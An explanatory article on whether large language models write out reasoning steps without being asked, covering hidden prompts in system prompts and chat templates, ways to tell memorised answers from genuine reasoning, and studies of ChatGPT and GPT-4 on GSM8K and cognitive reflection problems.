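# Reasoning without explicit prompting in large language models, and how to tell it from memorised solutions

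## What does it mean for a language model to reason without being asked?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by calculating how probable each possible next piece is, adding one piece, and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can give a *direct answer* to an arithmetic or logic problem, with nothing written before it, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Early models usually wrote the steps only if the prompt (the text a user supplies) asked for them or showed an example. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, models have often written the steps when given only the question.

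A language model that writes out steps without the user asking for them isn't necessarily reasoning unasked. The input may contain a hidden request for steps, and steps that look like reasoning may repeat a solution from the training data.

### Why writing steps helps

Engineers call the pieces of text *tokens*; a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the process as one function applied repeatedly. The network takes the tokens x₁ to xₙ and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program appends the most probable token as xₙ₊₁ (many products instead draw one at random, favouring the probable ones), and the network runs again on the longer text.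 The only new input to the second run is the token from the first.

This makes the text a kind of memory. Suppose a boxer throws 25 punches a minute and fights five rounds of three minutes. A model that has written "75 punches per round" can read that number back when it multiplies by five, whereas a model that answers at once has to carry the 75 inside a single run. *Galactica* (2022), a paper on a language model for science, compares the output text to a scratchpad and is one of the earlier works to call it an external working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, liken each intermediate token to the running state of an older type of network that updates its memory as it reads.

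Writing out steps also gives a model more computation. The model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each new token, so a direct answer gets one pass, and a hundred tokens of working before the answer add a hundred more. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. Li and colleagues prove that this number grows with the number of steps the transformer writes.

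### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with another exam question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions with no added text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base was the most likely to continue the text instead of answering.

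An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further on example requests and good replies, often with human feedback on which replies are better. A *reasoning model* has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, defines these models by their use of "internal reasoning tokens" before the response. Users may see these tokens in full, in summary or not at all.

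The difference can come entirely from training after pretraining. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has an Instruct version and a Thinking version with the same architecture, token vocabulary and pretraining text.

### How researchers first obtained the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight short problems with worked solutions and put them in the prompt before the question to be solved. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the example showed the working, it subtracted, added and reached the correct answer of 9.

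On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and became less accurate. On single-step problems, scores rose very little or fell.

Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the steps helps. When models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. It was also about the same when the chain of thought came after the answer. Writing just the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. The dots gave the models extra passes through the network but no intermediate results to read back. For these models, at least, extra computation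 was of little use unless they could write down the result of each pass for later passes to use.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then dropped the worked examples and added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step." The main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompting with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% on MultiArith.

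Accuracy depended greatly on the exact wording. Starting the reply with "First," gave 77.3%, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding no phrase.

However, the prompt that scored 17.7% followed the question with the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which leave a model little to do but print a number. A plainer ending, "The answer is", raised the score only to 22.7%. So Kojima and colleagues compared a prompt that encourages reasoning steps with one that nearly rules them out. They did not measure what the model would have written after the question alone, and any claim about reasoning without being asked depends on that condition.

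The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model size needed for chain-of-thought reasoning is shrinking, and attributes this partly to developers now training models directly on chains of thought.

### Where an instruction can hide

*Unprompted reasoning*, strictly defined, is a chain of thought that a model produces when its input contains the question but no instruction or example that calls for steps. Input here means every token that reaches the network, including any that a company's software adds. The common term "zero-shot" is much looser. It means only that the prompt contains no examples, so two zero-shot results may come from opposite instructions. One of the zero-shot prompts in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) requests "step by step reasoning before you answer", while the zero-shot prompt in *Automated Capability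 Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) requests the final answer directly.

A request to reason is often in the *system prompt*, text that a chatbot's operator puts before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the July and September 2024 prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5 said that, when given a maths or logic problem, Claude "thinks through it step by step before giving its final answer". The July prompts for Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3 had no such line, so anyone comparing the three models on Claude's website that summer was also comparing prompts. These prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, which programmers use to access the models, so the same model could receive the line on the website but not through the API.

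System prompts can also address recall. One for Claude Haiku 3.5 told the model to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, to make sure that the puzzle was not a new variant. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (Breunig, 2025) found that Anthropic had removed several such special-case instructions between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the newer model could still handle the one trick question Breunig tried, which asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". One question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that developers first correct a fault through the prompt and later through training.

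The *chat template* is even less visible. Software puts this fixed text around each message, marking who is speaking, so that a model trained on conversations recognises one. Some templates also call for reasoning. The template Qwen's developers supply for their maths models includes "Please reason step by step". The one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, describes an assistant who thinks before answering, and ends with a marker that opens a block of reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested both templates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 0.0% with the R1 template, 26.5% with the Qwen template and 38.2% with no template. They suspect that Qwen's developers had trained the base model on questions joined directly to their answers, a pattern that any template interrupts.

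The templates of some reasoning models make a strict test hard to run. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, note that the template of Qwen3-4B Thinking always opens a reasoning block. When they told the model not to reason, it still wrote 575 tokens on average. To get a direct answer, they had to insert a finished thought and close the block themselves. It is fair to count the opening marker as an instruction, because developers have trained the model to follow it with reasoning steps. On the strict definition, this model's reasoning is therefore prompted, even when the user hasn't asked for it.

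The wording around a question can steer a model toward reasoning or toward a direct answer. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a zero-shot prompt that ends in "Answer:", a milder version of the ending in Kojima and colleagues' baseline. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives base models little more than "Q:" and "A:" so that the prompt won't encourage any reasoning.

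The required form of the answer can matter more than all of these. Programmers often want replies in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of several words, with one field for the reason and one for the answer. In the mode that enforces valid JSON, the model always gave its answer before the reason, and it did far worse than when JSON was requested only through a written instruction.

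In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on hard competition maths when it could reason in prose, but 10% when it had to reply only by function call, a mode in which the model fills in the inputs of another program. In practice, it wrote no reasoning before the function call. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, showed no measurable loss when Fan required JSON with fields for the reasoning steps. A low score under a strict format may therefore be poor evidence of whether a model can reason, or whether it would without the format restriction.

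### What a clean test controls

It is safest to start by recording the exact sequence of tokens that enters the model, including the system prompt and template that the software adds. Testing through an API avoids the instructions that companies write for their chatbots, but not the template. The prompt should not begin the answer for the model or restrict the reply's format. The conversation should also contain no earlier turns with step-by-step work, because those serve as examples. The length limit should be high enough for the model to finish its reply. Fan traced most of one model's 36-point loss with JSON output to replies that reached the limit.

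Many reasoning models let the programmer choose a level of reasoning effort, and a test that doesn't choose one still runs at some level. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in the manual for its testing software that GPT-5.5 and later models then use a default set by OpenAI's servers. Reasoning cannot always be switched off. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and its successors GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject a request that sets the effort to "none". A test of these models can fix and report the level, but it cannot use that setting to get a direct answer for comparison.

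A comparison needs at least three versions of each question: one that asks for steps, one that forbids them and one that does neither. Singh and colleagues used all three. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B wrote a median of 372 tokens when asked for steps, 6 when told to answer directly and 254 when given only the task. The neutral replies were much closer in length to the replies with steps than to the direct answers, which is what we would expect to see in the output if the model were reasoning unprompted.

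However, a long reply is not enough to show that a model reasoned without being asked. Singh and colleagues also scored how closely neutral replies resembled step-by-step ones on six other measures. Before they corrected for length, single-step sums and simple factual questions often scored high too, although neither needs step-by-step working. A model can be wordy without working anything out, so someone has to check that the reply gives intermediate results before the answer.

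### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose a test passes all of these checks, and the model writes out steps and gets the right answer. There are still at least four ways in which it could have done so. A problem that Kojima and colleagues used as their opening illustration shows the difference. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of those are blue, and the task is to count the blue ones. The answer is 4. (In their illustration GPT-3 answered 8 when it had to reply at once, which is where one arrives after the first halving.)

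The model may be reproducing an answer because its training data included this exact problem. This is called *verbatim recall*, and it is a real possibility here because a well-known 2022 paper contains both the problem and its solution. The model can recall the steps along with the answer, so a response that includes the steps could still be verbatim recall.

The model may instead have learned a *solution template* from many similar exercises. This is a fixed shortcut for solving a familiar type of problem, which the model applies because of how the problem looks. Here the words "half" and "half of" might trigger the rule "divide the first number by four". Solution templates are unrelated to chat templates.

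A *general method* learned from many examples works for any numbers, any fractions and chains of any length. For problems of this sort, the method is to find the whole, take the stated fraction of it, and use the result as the whole for the next fraction.

The last route is a *search* for steps suited to this problem. The model works out what the question asks for, tries a step, checks whether it has brought the answer closer, and changes course if it has not. Nobody needs to search to solve the juggler problem as it stands, which is one reason why success on it reveals so little. Small changes separate the routes:

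| Route | Original problem | 24 balls instead of 16 | A quarter of the golf balls are blue | Half of *all* the balls are blue, and 3 balls are neither golf balls nor blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbatim recall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Solution template: divide by four | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| General method for a fraction of a fraction | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4, or no answer |
| Successful search | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

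In the last column, the answer can no longer be found by taking a fraction of a fraction. There are 8 golf balls and 8 blue balls, and 13 balls are golf balls, blue, or both, so 8 + 8 − 13 = 3 must be both. A solver who knows only the fraction method has to notice that it doesn't fit and find another.

The rows describe pure cases, but a model may recall part of a solution and work out the rest, or use a template on one problem and a method on a similar one. It may also use a correct method but make an arithmetic error, so a wrong answer to a changed problem does not by itself prove that the model recalled the right answer to the original.

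### A three-way division and its disputed borders

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, May 2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. *Memorization* is the near-exact reproduction of a sequence seen before, and it usually survives only small changes of wording. *Comprehension* is the use of learned associations, which hold up under paraphrase but involve no explicit step-by-step search. *Reasoning* is a search through intermediate concepts until the question connects to an answer.

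They make the last definition precise. From an input x, the system computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. Each state determines which function comes next, and the process stops at the first state sₖ that satisfies a test H(x, sₖ) = 1. A process with several steps meets this definition only if both the choice of steps and the moment of stopping depend on the problem.

Verbatim recall corresponds to what Nwadike and colleagues call memorization, and search to what they call reasoning. Their category of comprehension seems to include both solution templates and general methods. They ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to search for a solution to the next problem, while the second may solve it by what they call "muscle memory".

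The thought is reasonable, but it introduces a second standard. Under the formal definition, whether a system is reasoning depends on what it does with the problem in front of it, whereas in the muscle-memory passage it depends on how much practice the system has had. These standards can give different answers. For example, the schoolbook way to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers is to divide the larger by the smaller, replace the pair with the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. Each step depends on the one before, and the number of steps depends on the input, so a model that carries out the procedure in writing is reasoning by the formal definition. The muscle-memory passage suggests that it is not if it has seen ten thousand worked examples.

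Comprehension is also a broad category. Nwadike and colleagues include *grokking* in it, where a network first fits its training examples and only much later succeeds on examples it has never seen. They define comprehension as "token-level factual associations", which describes a model that links "people" with "populated areas" much better than it describes a network that has learned a rule covering unseen cases. Dividing by four and applying each fraction to the correct whole would both count as comprehension, though the first method fails when a half in the problem becomes a quarter. Keeping four routes separate preserves this distinction, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model will solve the next problem.

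Memorization and comprehension differ by degree, as Nwadike and colleagues partly concede when they call memorization a degenerate case of comprehension. Each experimenter chooses how much rewording an answer must survive before it stops counting as recall. The border between method and search also depends on what the solver already knows. The last juggler problem is routine for someone who has learned to count overlapping groups, while someone who hasn't must discover the idea. Both may write down the same line of arithmetic.

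## Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 write out steps when nobody asked them to?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote out steps unprompted on many problems that call for arithmetic or algebra. On some other kinds of problem, ChatGPT often answered immediately, even where steps would have helped it a lot. Much of the early evidence comes from two studies published in 2023. One compared ChatGPT's accuracy under different prompts, and the other counted how many replies contained steps and then added an instruction not to write any.

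### One set of questions, three prompts

In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on twelve sets of questions soon after OpenAI opened the model to programmers. They asked each question in three ways.

The first prompt was the question, Q, followed by a few trigger words, T, such as "the answer (Arabic numerals) is", so the model M gave the answer A = M([Q; T]). Kojima and colleagues had used the same ending for their baseline.

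The second prompt contained only the question. The answer in a free-form reply can be hard to pick out of a paragraph, so Chen and colleagues needed a second query to extract it. They first obtained a reply, C = M([Q]), then sent it back with the question and the trigger words, and scored the result, A = M([C; Q; T]). They added the trigger words only after the model had finished C, so the words could not affect any steps in it.

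The third prompt used the same two stages but added the instruction P, "Let's think step-by-step", to the first query, so that C = M([Q; P]).

The second prompt is the condition that Kojima and colleagues left out, and it comes close to the strict definition of unprompted reasoning. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, "Q:" stands before the question and "A:" after it, which if anything invites a short answer. They do not report the full text that reached the model, so a hidden request for steps remains possible. But a hidden request would have applied to all twelve tasks, and the results differed greatly from task to task. These are ChatGPT's accuracies in percent:

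| Task | Answer cue | Question only | "Let's think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| MultiArith (multi-step sums in words) | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
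| Date understanding | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |
| Coin flips | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| StrategyQA (questions needing several facts) | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT got about 420 more of the 1,319 questions right when it saw the question alone than when the prompt pushed it to answer at once. Adding an instruction to think step by step to the question made almost no further difference, though the same instruction had nearly quadrupled GPT-3's score. Chen and colleagues stress that the instruction lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on four of the six arithmetic sets, but the drop on GSM8K was only about 18 questions, too few to show that it did harm.

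Last-letter concatenation, which involves joining the last letters of several words, gave the opposite result. ChatGPT scored 2.6% when it saw only the question (a chart in the same paper gives 3.2%) and 70.4% with the instruction. It could therefore do the task in steps, but didn't when given only the question.

In the shuffled-objects task, people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. In one example, Alice starts with a brown ball, Bob with a red one and Claire with a purple one. Bob and Claire swap, then Alice and Claire, then Alice and Bob. Bob gets the purple ball in the first swap and the red one in the last. Given only the question of which ball Bob ends up with, ChatGPT replied "brown ball" with no working. When asked for steps, it went through the swaps and correctly chose red, although its last line also gave Alice the brown ball, which Claire held by then.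 Across the task, ChatGPT did slightly worse than the one-in-three accuracy of guessing until it was asked for steps.

The coin-flip scores are harder to interpret. The question is whether a coin still shows heads after several people have flipped it or left it alone. The answer is yes or no, so guessing should score about 50%, but ChatGPT scored well below that under all three prompts. Perhaps many of its replies contained no clear yes or no.

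Accuracy is only indirect evidence that a model wrote out steps. Chen and colleagues write that ChatGPT produced steps for most questions on some datasets, but they give no count. Their tables also have no GPT-3 scores for prompts containing only the question, so their evidence that older models responded differently to such prompts is a single printed example. It asks how many blocks in a tower of 32 are red if 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. ChatGPT set up an equation and correctly answered 20, while two versions of GPT-3 replied in one sentence each, with 8 and 16.

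### The memorised-instruction hypothesis

Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT wrote out steps for arithmetic word problems because it had memorised the instruction to do so. They argue that OpenAI probably trained the model, during instruction tuning, on arithmetic problems paired with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The model would then have learned to associate such problems with the request, and followed it even when the prompt left it out. This would explain why adding the instruction helped so little on arithmetic, and they speculate that the explicit instruction may even have interfered with the memorised one. On this account, ChatGPT did not write out steps unasked on the last-letter and shuffled-object tasks because its training data had never paired them with the instruction.

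If the hypothesis is right, outsiders can learn something about a company's secret training data by comparing prompts. Chen and colleagues call this a *dataset inference attack*. If adding "Let's think step-by-step" doesn't improve a model's results on a dataset, they suspect that the model was trained on that dataset with that instruction. They infer from their results that ChatGPT's training included most of the arithmetic sets and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but not the other tasks. They say confirming this would take more rigorous tests. They also point to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which stated that the company had included examples from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, in the model's training data.

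An instruction can fail to help for reasons other than memorisation, so its failure is weak evidence about what was in the training data. The instruction lowered GPT-3's accuracy too, from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub. By the same reasoning, GPT-3 would have memorised the instruction for those datasets, yet Chen and colleagues use GPT-3 as their example of a model that had not memorised it. A simpler explanation is that these questions rarely need intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues had already found that a chain of thought helps little on single-step problems.

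Date understanding doesn't fit the proposed division between arithmetic and everything else. ChatGPT's score rose by 21.9 points when it was given only the question, and the instruction added only 2.7 more, the same pattern as on GSM8K. Either OpenAI's data also included date problems with the instruction, or what ChatGPT had learned extended to problems that resemble arithmetic. The second explanation is plausible, because working out a date usually means adding or subtracting days.

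Instruction tuning in general can't explain the difference between the models either, because text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version in Chen and colleagues' tables, was also instruction-tuned. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe instruction tuning as the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. If training made ChatGPT write steps unasked, the cause must be something more specific, such as the content of the later training examples or the kind of reply that human raters preferred.

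Several explanations remain possible. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, think it likely that OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT and GPT-4 on chain-of-thought reasoning in general, which would not require any particular dataset or instruction. People who rate chatbot replies may also prefer maths answers that show their working. The ability may also predate instruction tuning, since Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found step-by-step solutions among the less probable continuations of models that had only been pretrained.

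A rival explanation that says only that the model reasons when reasoning is useful can't easily account for the failure on last letters, where steps would have been more useful than on any other task in the table. ChatGPT seems to have responded to how a problem looked, and a word problem with prices or quantities looks like something that people solve on paper. That part of the hypothesis still holds, but we can't tell from the prompts whether the association came from OpenAI's instruction data or from the many worked sums in ordinary text. Researchers can check this directly only in models with open training histories. The unevenness across tasks may also be limited to models of that period. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning generate chains of reasoning whatever the style of the prompt.

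### A notation from GSM8K

One of ChatGPT's unprompted replies contains a more direct clue about its training. In its answer to the earlier question about a boxer's punches over five rounds, ChatGPT wrote the first calculation as `25*3=<<25*3=75>>75` and the second as `75*5=<<75*5=375>>375`. Few people would repeat the whole calculation inside double angle brackets before writing the result.

The notation comes from GSM8K. On the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, a solution about selling clips reads `48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24`, with the same brackets in the same place. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, calls these brackets calculator annotations. OpenAI used a mixture of fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model to add them after contractors had written the solutions.

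When a model trained on GSM8K wrote an opening bracket, an expression and an equals sign, OpenAI's software calculated the expression and inserted the result in place of the model's own next tokens, which prevented arithmetic errors. In training, the bracketed annotations were ordinary text to predict, so a model could learn to write them as a matter of style and keep doing so with no calculator attached. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) describes the notation as jargon that a generalist model would not use by default.

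So ChatGPT's training data very probably included solutions in GSM8K's format, either from the dataset itself or from copies and imitations of it. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that ChatGPT was trained on problems like these with the steps written out. It doesn't show that the data also contained an instruction to write out the steps.

It also isn't evidence that ChatGPT had seen this particular problem. The question probably comes from GSM8K, since *Reasoning Graph Enhanced Exemplars Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2024) poses it after worked examples in the same notation. But GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, enough for a model to learn the format and apply it to a new problem. The end of the reply also suggests that ChatGPT wasn't reciting a GSM8K solution word for word. GSM8K solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, but ChatGPT wrote `\boxed{375}`, the convention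 in the MATH dataset.

When Chen and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step" to the same question, ChatGPT's reply no longer contained brackets. It explained in full sentences that it would first find the number of punches in one round, and then multiplied by five. The numbers were the same as in its reply to the bare question, but that reply had followed a dataset's format, while this one was written as an explanation for a reader. A single pair of replies can't establish a rule, but this difference is what one would expect if the model had learned at least two separate ways of writing steps.

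### Trick questions for people and models

In the second study, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, problems that psychologists use to test whether people answer too quickly.

Most of these were variants of the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, a set of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. They come in three types, and the team used 50 problems of each:

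- **Type 1** gives the total price of two items and the difference between them. People tend to subtract one number from the other.
- **Type 2** concerns workers who work in parallel. If 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, how long do 5 cleaners take for 5 rooms? The tempting answer is 5 hours and the right one is 2.
- **Type 3** concerns something that keeps doubling. If a patch of moss takes 264 days to cover a rock, people tend to say that it covered half the rock after 132 days. It did so after 263, one doubling before the end.

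The team added 50 *semantic illusions*, questions with a false assumption, such as one asking where whales have their gills. They avoided the original wording of the classic problems because a model could have memorised it along with the answers. Freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the type 3 problems and the illusions, and the team generated the other two types automatically.

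For comparison, the team recruited 500 people online in June 2023 and gave each of them one problem of each kind. They dropped 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help, which left 455. Researchers scored the models' replies by hand. The results for the 150 reflection problems are below. Replies not counted there were wrong in some other way.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Replies with steps |
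|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | not measured |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 85% |

Chen and colleagues did not provide this count, and the change is abrupt. The model just before ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, replied with a brief phrase or a single sentence every time. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) quotes Kosinski as saying that GPT-3, given just the task, "never uses any step-by-step reasoning". Since the problems were new, memory of these exact questions can't explain the steps that ChatGPT wrote. If it was following a memorised instruction, the trigger must have been a broad type of problem.

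The older models and the chat models received different prompts. For the older models, the team put "Question:" before each problem and "Answer:" after it, while the chat models saw the problem and a standard system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." That prompt doesn't mention steps, so the steps ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote still count as unprompted. But "Answer:" may have led GPT-3 to reply more briefly, which would exaggerate the difference between it and the chat models. The red blocks example makes this less of a concern, because Chen and colleagues used the same labels for every model there and only ChatGPT wrote steps.

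GPT-3 wrote out steps in every reply when the team added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", and its accuracy rose from 5% to 28%. The tempting answers fell from 80% to 29% of replies, but other errors rose from 15% to 43% because the model often chose a bad strategy or carried out a good one badly. The wording of the prompt mattered, as it had for Kojima and colleagues. With "Let's think step by step", Hagendorff and Fabi got only 18% correct, and the tempting answer still made up 71% of replies.

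ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out steps nearly every time but still got about two problems in five wrong. Hagendorff and Fabi found that most of its failures were calculation errors on the doubling problems. Their version of the study gives ChatGPT-3.5 a score of 78% on the reflection problems, while the other version gives 59% under what appear to be the same settings, so neither figure should be taken as exact. GPT-4's scores in the two versions differ by less than three points.

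### The rice cooker, with and without algebra

One type 1 problem shows how writing out steps can help, and how a model might solve it without them. A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together. The processor costs $40 more than the other appliance, and the task is to find the price of the rice cooker.

Let r be its price in dollars. The food processor then costs r + 40, and the two prices add up to 200:

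r + (r + 40) = 200
2r + 40 = 200
2r = 160
r = 80

The rice cooker costs $80 and the food processor $120, a difference of $40 and a total of $200. text-davinci-003 answered $160, which is 200 minus 40. That is also the number in the third line of the algebra, so the wrong answer amounts to stopping just before the last division. If a model writes out "2r = 160", it can use that line to work out that 160 is twice the rice cooker's price.

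There is a quicker way. If the total is T and the difference is D, the same algebra gives the price of the cheaper item as

r = (T − D) / 2.

Anyone who knows this formula can subtract 40 from 200, halve the result and skip the equation. The formula works for every problem of this type that asks for the price of the cheaper item. To find the price of the more expensive item, you add the difference instead: (200 + 40) / 2 = 120. The formula is a solution template in the sense used earlier. It gives correct answers to problems the model has never seen, and it takes so few operations that a model may not need to write any of them down.

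To test whether the chat models needed to write out steps, the team told them not to. Each problem now ended with a request for "the shortest possible answer" and the words "do not explain your reasoning", according to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a longer version of the study that the team later extended to GPT-4. The share of replies with steps dropped to zero, from 97% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4.

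Accuracy changed little without the written steps. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's score changed by four points, which could easily be due to chance. The steps made some difference for GPT-4, which gave no tempting wrong answers with them but gave such answers in 10% of replies without them, or about 15 of the 150 problems. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote steps almost every time, but they brought no measurable benefit on average. They may have corrected some answers and spoiled others.

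On GSM8K, by contrast, ChatGPT's accuracy was 75.8% on the bare question and 44.0% when the prompt pushed it to answer at once. The two studies suppressed the steps in different ways, but the difference in problems probably matters more. GSM8K problems typically take two to eight operations, according to *Tandem Training for Language Models*, and the operations vary from one problem to the next, so no single formula covers them. Each type of reflection problem has a formula that covers nearly all its cases. ChatGPT wrote steps for both kinds of problem, so only the results without steps show which kind it could solve without them.

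### How GPT-3 learned the shortcuts

To explore where a model might get such formulas, the team tested text-davinci-003, which almost always fell for the trick. Before each problem, they placed up to 49 others of the same type, each with its correct solution. These examples added text to the model's input but left the network itself unchanged.

| Type | Shortcut | Correct with no examples | Correct with examples |
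|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (parallel workers) | repeat the time given | 2% | 92% after 2 examples |
| 3 (doubling) | total time minus one unit | 12% | 92% after 7 examples |
| 1 (two prices) | (total − difference) / 2 | 0% | 78% after 30 examples |

GPT-3 needed fewer examples when the shortcut was simpler. Two were enough when it only had to copy a number from the question, but it needed about thirty when it had to subtract and then halve. With enough examples, it got most of the problems right without algebra or an instruction to think carefully. Hagendorff and Fabi found that GPT-3 got 77.5% of all 200 tasks right, including the illusions, when it saw 45 examples before each question. ChatGPT got 79.5% with no examples.

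This may help explain how GPT-4 scored 88% without writing out steps. Type 1 is modelled on the famous bat-and-ball problem, and the internet has many variants and explanations of it. If thirty examples in a prompt can raise a model's score from 0% to 78%, a larger number in the training data might have a similar effect. The team say ChatGPT had probably encountered enough problems of this kind to answer them by what they call intuition. They also list as a limitation that some models may have solved the more formulaic types "from memory".

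The experiment shows only that exposure could produce the result. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such problems the training data contained, though Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had fine-tuned the models on this test. GPT-4 may also have worked out the price within a single run, without writing anything, because finding r takes only a couple of operations and a large transformer has dozens of layers in which to do them. The team rule out silent deliberation on the ground that these models have no internal process for it. That seems too quick, since a fixed number of layers limits the length of a hidden calculation but doesn't exclude a short one. They looked only at what the models wrote, and recommend that others study the activity inside the networks.

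There is better evidence that GPT-3 relied on surface patterns when it got the problems wrong. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" from the type 1 problems, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Without the phrase, the food processor simply costs $40, so subtracting 40 from 200 gives the right answer. When they removed the doubling from the type 3 problems, GPT-3 got 98% right. A model that always subtracts on type 1 problems and always divides on type 3 problems would get almost exactly these scores on both the original and changed versions.

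Some of the type 3 problems could, by accident, distinguish a shortcut from an understanding of the problem. In one, the depth of snow doubles every two hours and reaches a metre after 20 hours. The snow was half a metre deep at 18 hours, but a model that has learned to subtract one from the total will say 19. In another, the *speed* at which concrete dries doubles each day, and the concrete is fully dry after four days. If it dries by one part on the first day, it dries by two, four and eight parts over the next three days, 15 in all. After three days it has dried by only 7 parts, so a careful solver would say it takes slightly more than three days to half dry. The shortcut gives exactly three days, and a scorer who expects that answer would mark the careful one wrong. The published averages combine these cases with the ordinary ones, so they don't show which kind of answer GPT-4 gave.

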